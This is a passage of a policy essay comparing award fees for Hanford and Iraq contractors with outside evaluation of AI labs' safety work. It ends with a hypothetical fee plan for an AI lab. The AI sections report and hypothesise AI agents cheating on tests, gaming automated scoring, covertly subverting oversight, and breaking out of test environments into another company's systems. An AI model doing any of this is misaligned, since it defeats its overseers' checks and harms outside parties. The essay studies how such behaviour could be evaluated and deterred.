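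The criteria changed as well. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General, the plan for one period had five equally weighted criteria, one of which was environment, safety and health. In 2019 officials rated those subjects and quality assurance together as "very good", ExchangeMonitor reported. Neither list had a separate line for safety culture, so an outsider cannot compare the 65 from 2012 with later ratings.

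The work being rated also changed. Bechtel was still building the facility for the less radioactive waste when the U.S. Department of Energy, in its announcement for 2018, told the company to keep improving in several areas. According to the department, the 2021 score included an "excellent" for design work on the facility for the most radioactive waste. The 92 percent in the department's *Waste Treatment Plant Contractor at Hanford Earns 92% of Available Fee* (2024) was for work on that facility alone. Rating a design effort that is restarting is a different task from rating a nearly finished building.

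The fee pool also grew. It was about $7.9 million a year from 2018 through 2020, and the $6.5 million that the U.S. Department of Energy (2023) reported for 2022 implies a pool of about the same size. For 2024 the department paid $14.2 million, or 95 percent of the available fee, which implies a pool of almost $15 million (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

Most of Bechtel's potential profit lay outside the award fee. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2017 that the company would forfeit more than $150 million in fees if the plant did not begin treating the less radioactive waste in 2022. That is about 19 times the 2018 award-fee pool, of which safety was only one part. A manager who compared the two sums would have had a much stronger reason to finish than to raise a concern that might cause a delay. Tri-Cities Business News reported that the plant began commissioning in October 2025, in time for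 a later court deadline.

The officials' written comments are more useful than the overall scores. In 2012, officials had significant concerns about how Bechtel corrected problems. The overall score had risen by 20 points by 2020, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *Hanford WTP Contractor Earns 70% of Available Fee in Calendar Year 2020* (2021) still listed implementing corrective actions as an area for improvement, along with "maturing the plant operations culture". Ratings for individual criteria also help, and the six for 2020 ranged from "good" to "excellent".

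The record shows that a board can give low scores for years to a contractor it cannot easily replace. The rise from 48 to 95 percent could mean that Bechtel improved, that its work became easier to do well, or that officials became more generous. To tell which, an outsider would need evidence from a source that did not set the fee, such as the safety board's reports.

### KBR and the electrocutions in Iraq

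The feared accident had not happened at Hanford, but in Iraq the Army had to set a fee after people had died. KBR fed and housed American troops there and maintained many of their buildings under a contract that reimbursed its costs and paid a small base fee plus an award fee.

On January 2, 2008, Staff Sergeant Ryan Maseth, a Green Beret, died in a shower on a base in Baghdad when an ungrounded water pump electrified the plumbing. He was one of at least 16 American service members electrocuted in Iraq, although not all of the deaths involved buildings that KBR maintained. In September 2008 the Pentagon's contract managers formally cited KBR for serious failures in its electrical work.

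In July 2009, the Pentagon's inspector general blamed both KBR and the military for Maseth's death. KBR had not grounded equipment when installing it or reported grounding problems that it found during maintenance. Military commanders had not made sure that renovations were sound, and the Army had not set clear electrical standards. The following month, Army criminal investigators decided that they did not have enough evidence to hold anyone criminally responsible.

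The Army had kept paying award fees in the meantime. Pentagon documents that Senate Democrats released at a hearing in May 2009 showed more than $80 million in award fees to KBR for work in 2007 and 2008, including over $30 million paid after Maseth's death. Boards score a period after it ends, so some of the $30 million could have been for work done before he died. The fee also covered many services, so a board could have marked KBR down for wiring and still rated its meals highly.

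In February 2010 KBR disclosed that the Army would pay it no award fee for its work in Iraq from January through April 2008, the period that included Maseth's death. KBR could have earned up to about $25 million. The Army could refuse the fee because it had not yet decided the amount for that period. If it had already paid, it would have needed a legal right to take the money back.

### The law and the Pentagon's clause

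Congress addressed that gap in Section 823 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2010, which became law in October 2009. The section required the Pentagon to consider reducing or denying award fees when a contractor endangers government personnel, and to provide for recovering fees already paid. In January 2011, Congress extended the authority to contractors outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

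The Pentagon put this into a standard contract clause, *Award Fee Reduction or Denial for Jeopardizing the Health or Safety of Government Personnel*. Officials can use it to cut the fee for the period in which the incident occurred, and to recover fee they have already paid for that period, if all of the following are true:

- someone working for the government died or suffered an injury that caused permanent disability;
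- the contractor caused the harm through gross negligence or reckless disregard for safety, or was liable for a subcontractor that did;
- a formal process established this, such as a criminal conviction, a civil or administrative finding of fault with a financial penalty, or a settlement in which the contractor acknowledged fault.

These conditions protect a contractor from losing its profit because of an accusation, but they also make the clause hard to use. No criminal case followed Maseth's death, so the Army's refusal in 2010 relied on its ordinary discretion over the award fee, which does not require a finding of gross negligence. A contractor that settles and denies wrongdoing, as AECOM did over Tamosaitis, would not meet the third condition. The clause is most useful when proof emerges after the board has paid.

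It also covers only government personnel, so the death of a contractor's own employee does not count. Nor does a dangerous fault that someone notices before it causes harm.

### Paying for work, for closure or for no accidents

In the Hanford and Iraq cases, officials used safety fees to pay contractors for doing safety work, for closing safety issues, or for having no accidents.

| What the fee rewards | Example | How a contractor could earn it without improving safety |
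|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Credit for training more than 300 managers at Hanford | Hold the training and ignore what people report |
| Closing an issue | About $5 million for closing the mixing issue | Narrow the question or accept weak evidence |
| No accidents | KBR's fee, once the Army refused it over the electrocutions | Be lucky, or fail to report injuries |

Paying for safety work is the easiest of these to defend while a plant is still under construction. Tamosaitis's group tested the process for separating the waste in a pilot plant that cost more than $100 million, and earned Bechtel and URS $3.8 million by finishing on schedule in March 2009. A payment like this can be the same whether the results are good or bad, in which case the contractor has no financial reason to hide bad ones. But the contractor can run an undemanding test, so someone has to judge whether the test was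 good.

A fee for closing a safety issue comes closer to rewarding what the government wants, which is a resolved hazard, but it also means the contractor needs a particular answer by a particular date. Under the terms Tamosaitis described, a large-scale test that ran past June 30 would have cost Bechtel about $5 million even if it proved the design safe. The all-or-nothing rule made this worse, because a company that was almost finished would lose as much as one that had not started.

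In 2018 Bechtel earned $6.65 million when the Energy Department approved its safety analysis for the facility that treats the less radioactive waste. The department approved the analysis ten days after Bechtel submitted it, on the condition that Bechtel complete further safety improvements and, later, a hazard assessment. A whistleblower alleged that the department had paid for unfinished work. The inspector general disagreed, because the contract required only approval and contractors are expected under federal rules to keep updating such an analysis. The payment and the conditions were both proper, but the fee did not depend on Bechtel meeting the conditions.

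Officials can also refuse to pay a fee. Bechtel asked the same office for $4.5 million for showing that the plant would need less sodium, and the office turned it down in 2013 and again in 2015 because of unresolved technical issues. Later in 2015, after months of discussion, officials accepted results from other tests as equivalent and paid. The inspector general thought this reasonable, though the decision had divided the staff. Refusing may have been easier because this fee was for reducing cost and did not depend on meeting a deadline.

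A fee that depends on having no accidents rewards careful contractors only slightly more than careless ones, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose a careless contractor has a 2 percent chance of a fatal accident in a four-month period, and a careful one has a 0.5 percent chance. If the Army refuses a $25 million fee only after a death, the careless contractor still collects it 98 percent of the time and the careful one 99.5 percent of the time. Being careful therefore earns a contractor an average of $375,000 more per period, or 1.5 percent of the fee. Recovering fees from earlier periods would increase the difference, but the Pentagon's clause allows recovery only for the period in which the incident occurred.

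Injury counts provide more data because minor injuries are common, and Hanford's worker-safety score of 85 in 2012 was based largely on them. But they measure falls and cuts better than the risk of a nuclear accident, and they can leave out obvious warnings. In the same evaluation, officials noted that a failed weld had let a 558-pound steel beam fall 62 feet, and that Bechtel had not effectively completed its corrective actions. An accident like this doesn't affect the injury rate if nobody is hurt. Tying fee to that rate also gives a contractor a reason not to record injuries, whereas paying it to report and fix close calls encourages it to document them.

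## Who judges AI labs' safety work now, and how?

Several outside groups judge AI labs' safety work, and they run into many of the problems that award-fee boards had. One panel publishes letter grades, a few small organizations send staff into the labs, and governments have begun to ask for outside checks. No government board scores a lab's safety work and sets its profit accordingly, as the Energy Department did with Bechtel.

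### Letter grades from seven reviewers

The closest thing to an evaluation board is the panel behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, and the process had four steps:

1. Staff collected evidence available up to June 3, mostly public documents, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, and five companies answered.
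2. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders can test a model before release and whether employees can safely report concerns.
3. Seven academics and governance experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator.
4. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the domains.

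The reviewers graded against absolute standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A. None did, in any domain.

| Company | Score (A = 4.0) | Grade, July 2026 | Grade in previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
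| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The letter grades depend partly on rounding. On the institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- is worth 2.7. The table rounds each score down to a grade on this scale, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B- and raised xAI from an F to a D-. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its 2.28 was two hundredths of a point short, though the institute called the same score a C+ elsewhere in the document.

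The institute kept individual grades confidential and did not publish the spread between reviewers, so a domain grade of C+ could mean that everyone chose C+ or that some reviewers gave an A and others a D. The published comments show some disagreement. For example, some reviewers found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Award-fee boards also have to decide whether an absence of reported problems counts in a contractor's favor when they have no other evidence about an area.

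These grades are much lower than the scores contractors usually receive. The reviewers have little reason to be lenient, because they don't need the companies' cooperation on a shared project and a low grade takes no money from anyone. But they know much less than a program office does. The institute acknowledged it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also said its method may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture.

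Some indicators measure cooperation more than safety. Ten of the 37 concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Pentagon boards used to reward similar responsiveness. Anthropic's best grade was a B+ for information sharing, and its worst was a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The two domains count equally toward the overall grade.

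*Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, told AFP the framework did not suit its approach. The complaint is fair for some indicators, because a developer cannot easily monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But any company can publish a whistleblower policy, so the complaint doesn't explain the F for governance. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey without a response. Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not return the survey either.

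The only penalty for a bad grade is some loss of reputation. The reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic still ranked first, though the institute urged it to restore its promise. Axios covered the retreat in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

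### Evaluators inside the labs

Until September 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models or reviewed what the labs had written about them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did both. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models could automate AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR's staff examine their most capable internal models. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it noted.

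Labs came under more pressure after OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. It also admitted that no standards existed for what evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

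Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture has a greater conflict of interest than a Pentagon award-fee board, whose members work for the customer. If Accenture wrote a harsh report, it could lose both the evaluation work and its other business with Anthropic.

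As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

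On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can redact limited categories of information, such as customer data and some model architecture details. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

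Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and METR is the only one in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can still publish without approval, while those in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government agency with legal powers, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation.

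### What redactions do to a finding

A METR study from November shows that evaluators can get extensive access to a lab but may be able to share little of the evidence. The study was separate from the embedded program and began before it. METR's researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

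METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

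Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risk METR was studying. The second reason is good, but the company deciding what is too dangerous to publish also benefits from keeping it secret. Readers could check many of GAO's conclusions because it published its figures on fees, but readers of METR's report have to trust METR's interpretation.

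### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations on November 16. The table lists them with Anthropic's two main evaluators. "Alignment" here means whether a model does what its developers intend.

| Evaluator | Lab | Subject | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact certain categories |
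| Accenture (Faculty) | Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Four months, with limits on talking to staff |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in one large training run, and the systems that monitor models | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
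| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

None of them will give OpenAI a grade. Apollo, whose plan has the clearest standard, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting oversight, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Evidence can contradict these claims, and a finding that one is false would be more useful to outsiders than a lower score in a broad category, provided Apollo's staff can see enough to reach it.

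Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with "scoped rules of access". If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

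Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, quoted these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of assessors and the investigations but argued that the program fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

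The rule on confirmation protects OpenAI from rumors, but it would matter most in a dispute like the one at Hanford, where Walter Tamosaitis said the mixing problem was unresolved and his managers disagreed. An evaluator judging that dispute would need test data as well as Tamosaitis's account.

Employees also have to feel free to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less from employees who are afraid.

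METR says on its website that it accepts no payment for risk assessments, which avoids one obvious conflict of interest, although labs give it access and free use of their models. It still needs the labs' permission to do the work. Each lab also chooses its evaluators, whereas a Pentagon contractor cannot choose the board that evaluates it.

The labs have not promised to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

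### The White House accord and state laws

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a board committee, and a partnership with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", but the government cannot enforce it. A board committee could help if it received evaluators' reports directly and could delay a release, though its members owe their duties to the company.

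The accord's wording is also loose enough that a company could satisfy it with either an audit or an evaluation. An auditor normally checks a company against a known standard, while an evaluator may investigate one question with whatever method fits. OpenAI presented its four short assessments as support for its commitments.

State law is more binding but requires less outside judgment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require them to hire an auditor. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers relevant provisions from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as background, but told them to use their own judgment rather than grade against the laws.

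California also sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a court can impose a penalty and, unlike any embedded evaluator, compel documents and testimony. It will also judge OpenAI's conduct after the harm, as the Army did with KBR.

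### What the government pays AI labs for

The US government has mostly bought AI from the leading labs at agreed prices. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI to build prototypes, under a type of contract exempt from most of the FAR. The Pentagon described the payment as a "fixed amount". Agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI followed in July, each worth up to $200 million. In August the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged for them to use ChatGPT and Claude for $1.

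The officials who made these announcements did not describe any payment that depends on a judgment of the lab's safety work. An award fee would not fit most of these deals easily, because the government is not reimbursing the lab's costs. A lab that sells access to a finished model has already paid for most of the development, including the safety work, with its investors' money.

The contracts have addressed safety by limiting how the models are used. OpenAI (2026) said its agreement with the Pentagon allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to restrictions on directing autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud and keep its own safety software running, so that it could check that nobody broke the agreed limits. This lets the contractor check the government, in addition to the government checking the contractor as it does in an award-fee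 contract.

The lab that suffered the largest known financial consequence had insisted on stricter limits. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. The dispute was over who decides how the military uses a model, not how well Anthropic had tested it. Still, other labs could reasonably conclude that firm safety conditions can lose them government business.

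### Eleven hours or 270

An agency that wanted to avoid a panel's leniency might prefer to pay according to a measurement. One of the best known in the field is METR's time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks, records how long each one takes a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a longer horizon is more capable and may need stronger safeguards.

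In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 40 hours. It completes four honestly, fails three, and passes the other three by exploiting a flaw in the automatic scoring. There are at least three ways to count the cheating:

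- As failure, which gives a success rate of 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.
- Not at all, which leaves 4 out of 7, or 57 percent.
- As success, which gives 7 out of 10, or 70 percent.

Under the first rule the model's horizon is probably below 40 hours, and under the other two it is probably above. Counting cheating as failure suits a customer who wants the work done properly. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried might leave out runs with cheating, because the model might also have been able to do those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model gets past the scoring, which is a safety problem in itself.

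A formula that paid a lab according to its model's time horizon would therefore still depend on someone's judgment about cheating. If the contract did not set a rule for cheating in advance, officials would have to choose between 11 hours and 270 hours after they knew how much the lab would be paid under each. Officials at Savannah River made much the same kind of choice about Westinghouse's unclear savings target.

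## What would an award fee for an AI lab's safety work look like?

The government can tie a lab's profit to its safety work only if the lab works for it under a contract that pays a fee. The leading labs now mostly sell agencies access to models they have already built. Several researchers and a former deputy energy secretary have proposed ways to make labs contractors to a public AI project. Under such an arrangement, a fee would be one way to influence how carefully the labs work.

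### Proposals to make labs contractors

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is one of the most explicit proposals. Forethought, a research organization, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. An international organization would own the models and hire one or more labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build them. Member countries would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, but it would need allies' support to choose the lab, which would take a two-thirds vote.

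The precedent is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that a private company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies through competitive contracts to develop the technology. The network covered every continent by 1969. COMSAT could judge its contractors more easily than the managers of an AGI project could, because it could see whether a satellite relayed telephone calls.

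Other writers have suggested arrangements with a long award-fee history. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department] of Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, recommended the Energy Department's system of contractor-run laboratories. He argued that it would let the government support several competing AI companies while protecting each one's secrets. He wrote that about 14,000 federal officials supervise the department's 95,000 contractors, "at least theoretically!" Poneman was deputy energy secretary from 2009 through 2014, during the Hanford mixing dispute. He did not discuss fees in the paper.

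*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares its proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies to the Joint Strike Fighter program, which it acknowledges became notorious for cost overruns and delays. The Joint Strike Fighter program also rolled over all the unearned fee on its development contracts.

Some labs might not have a choice about accepting a government contract. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which examines a project under direct US government control, notes that the president may be able to use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts, although it is disputed whether that would work in practice. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a future in which the big labs merge or work under a body modeled on the physics laboratory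 CERN, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report by The Information.

Such a project is far from certain. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States does so by 2035. On average they gave a 34 percent chance to a government-led project, including 14 percent for a group of labs under government leadership and 9 percent for a single lab under contract. Their average 90 percent confidence interval was wide, from 11 to 61 percent.

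Governments can also avoid the question of profit by creating their own laboratory. Seven European countries launched an initiative on December 2, 2026, to set up a nonprofit AI laboratory, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. CERN instead chose a private partner, Mistral, to help develop an AI model for physics, but the two did not disclose a budget, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*.

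Neither Poneman nor Forethought specifies a fee. Forethought explains how investors would share the project's profits, but not what a lab would earn for its work. It leaves the project's members to decide later whether a company could sell the technology. The right to sell it could be worth far more than any fee, just as production orders are often worth more to a weapons maker than its profit on development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) includes among its open research questions what incentives might persuade companies to join a centralized project.

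### A sample plan

The plan below is hypothetical. It applies what auditors learned about defense, space and energy contractors to an AI lab, which the auditors did not do.

Suppose the Energy Department hires a lab for five years to develop AI agents for scientific research. These agents are programs that can carry out long tasks on their own. The department reimburses the lab's costs, which both sides expect to total $200 million. The lab can also earn an award fee for its safety work.

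| Term | Sample plan |
|---|---|
| Base fee | $6 million, or $600,000 every six months, whatever the scores |
| Award-fee pool | $14 million, or $1.4 million for each of ten six-month periods |
| Scores | 0 to 100 for each criterion, where 50 means the lab met the contract's requirements |
| Evaluation board | Five specialists from outside the project; project staff supply evidence but do not vote |
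| Fee-determining official | The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office outside the Energy Department |
| Recovery | The government can take back award fee until three years after the contract ends |

The lab earns no award fee on a criterion if its score is 50 or lower. Above 50, the share it earns rises evenly until a score of 100 pays everything:

*Percentage of the criterion's fee paid = 2 × (score − 50)*

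A score of 60 therefore pays 20 percent, and a score of 75 pays 50 percent. The fee has no sudden jump, so very little money depends on whether the board gives a lab a 49 or a 52.

The plan has five criteria:

- **Containment (30 percent).** The agents use only the computer systems they have permission to use, even when outside testers try to lure them out.
- **Detection (30 percent).** The lab's own monitoring notices forbidden behavior and stops it quickly.
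- **Testing (20 percent).** The lab completes ten planned tests for dangerous behavior and does them well, whatever the results.
- **Disclosure (10 percent).** The lab reports problems promptly and completely.
- **Correction (10 percent).** The lab fixes problems, and outside testers confirm that the fixes work.

Six months can be a long time in AI development. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that technical teams report to a project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of an agreed list of dangerous capabilities. The board in the sample plan could meet early after the same events.

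### Scoring a bad half-year

In the fifth period, the lab's agents escape from a security test and spend two days inside another company's computers. The lab's monitoring software records some of the activity, but nobody acts on the warnings until the other company complains. The lab tells the Energy Department the same day, publishes a detailed account, pauses training for six weeks and repairs its test environment. It also completes six of the ten tests planned for that half-year and does them well.

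This scenario is plausible. Inc. Russia reported that by October 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all gotten into external or internal systems despite their safety settings.

The board gives the following scores.

| Criterion | Fee available | Score | Fee earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | $420,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Detection | $420,000 | 20 | $0 |
| Testing | $280,000 | 60 | $56,000 |
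| Disclosure | $140,000 | 95 | $126,000 |
| Correction | $140,000 | 90 | $112,000 |
| Total | $1,400,000 | | $294,000 |

The lab earns 21 percent of the award fee. With the base fee, its profit for the half-year is $894,000 out of a possible $2 million.

Different criteria would produce a very different fee, even with the same evidence and scores. If the plan covered only disclosure and correction, weighted equally, the lab would earn 90 percent of one half and 80 percent of the other, for a total of $1.19 million. If it covered only containment, detection and testing, in their existing proportions, testing would be worth $350,000. The lab would earn 20 percent of that, so its whole award fee would be $70,000.

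| Criteria in the plan | Award fee | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|
| Only how the lab responded | $1,190,000 | 85% |
| Only what its agents and monitors did, and its tests | $70,000 | 5% |
| All five, as in the sample plan | $294,000 | 21% |

An agency could easily write the first of these plans by accident. Many of the Pentagon plans that GAO criticized rewarded responsiveness, and a lab that apologizes, explains and pauses is very responsive. Under such a plan, a lab could let its agents break into another company every six months and still earn 85 percent of the fee, as long as it handled each incident well.

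If a plan ignores the lab's response, the lab gains nothing by owning up. The sample plan gives only a fifth of the money to disclosure and correction, but in this half-year they account for $238,000 of the $294,000 the lab earns. That gives the lab some reason to report the break-in even after it has lost the money for containment.

The FAR's ban on award fees for unsatisfactory work could prevent the sample plan from working. If the board thought one break-in made the whole half-year unsatisfactory, it could not pay any fee, even for disclosure. The plan works only if the board can conclude that the lab's other work was good enough for an overall rating of satisfactory.

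### Applying the lessons

The board should start the lab's score at zero and make it earn each point. The lab finished only six of its ten planned tests, so it would get a 60 for testing and be paid $56,000. A board that started from 100 and deducted points for known failures might find none, because nobody ran the other four tests, and would then pay the full $280,000. Starting from zero matters more for safety than for most other work because a lab can avoid bad results by not looking for them.

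The contract should bar rollover of unearned fees. The lab failed to earn $1,106,000 in the bad half-year. Suppose officials rolled over 86 percent of that, the Pentagon's old average, and the lab later earned 93 percent of the rolled-over money. It would recover about $885,000, so the break-in would cost it only about $221,000. The FAR bans rollover, but an agency that hired a lab under an agreement exempt from most of the FAR, as the Pentagon did in 2025, would have to write the ban into the agreement.

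Under the FAR's 50 percent cap, a lab rated satisfactory could earn up to $700,000 of the award fee per period, but the sample plan pays nothing beyond the base fee for merely meeting requirements. Officials therefore have to decide what better than satisfactory means for safety. An agent that never breaks into anyone's computers is only doing what everyone expects, so the plan reserves high containment scores for agents that stay contained while outside testers try to lure them out.

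**The contract should allow recovery of fees already paid.** Suppose the lab had earned $1 million in each of the four earlier periods and expected $1 million again if it hid the break-in, but $294,000 if it disclosed it. Without recovery, the lab would gain $706,000 by hiding the break-in until the board had paid.

If the government could take back only the fee for the period of the break-in, the lab would still gain money on average by hiding it unless the chance of discovery were above about 71 percent. If the government could take back the fees for all five periods, that threshold would fall to about 14 percent. The Pentagon's safety clause would do little to encourage honesty about a break-in, because it applies only to deaths and serious injuries.

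Recovery should only reduce the lab's fee. Under a clause like NASA's for end-item contracts, the lab could earn back the fee it lost because of the break-in if its finished agents worked well.

The sample plan keeps project staff off the board because people tend to give generous ratings to contractors they must keep working with. It also gives the final decision to an official in a different department, which would be unusual. For similar reasons, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the team monitoring risks be separate from the people managing them.

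The people who decide the fee should also have nothing to gain from their decision. Unearned fee could go back to the Treasury, so that neither the project nor the board could spend it. Project managers might still lobby the board for a high score to avoid losing the money, but they would not have a vote.

The government should publish the lab's score on each criterion and the reasons for it. The lab's 21 percent would count as "satisfactory" on the FAR's scale, so if the government published only the label, the public would be told that the lab did satisfactory work in the half-year when its agents broke into another company. The lab will have legitimate secrets to protect, but the fee-determining official should decide what to remove. Otherwise the lab could withhold the evidence that best explains a low score, a possibility that outside readers of METR's study of Anthropic had to consider.

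**The contract should never pay for closing a safety question by a date.** The sample plan pays for completing tests, not for passing them, so the lab has no reason to prefer a reassuring result. Deadlines elsewhere in the contract could give it one. If the department also offered the lab $3 million for delivering a finished agent by a certain day, the six-week pause could cost the lab that money, which is more than twice the whole award fee for the period. The contract should therefore extend the deadline by the length of any safety pause.

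A lab might also discover that the work cannot continue safely. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project should be able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if compelling evidence shows that it cannot do so safely. But a lab that produced that evidence would end its own contract. If the project stopped after the fifth period, the lab would lose the chance to earn up to $10 million in base and award fees. The department could promise to pay the lab its average fee for the remaining periods if the project stopped for this reason. The board would then have to check that the lab was not simply giving up on a hard problem.

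### Where the comparison fails

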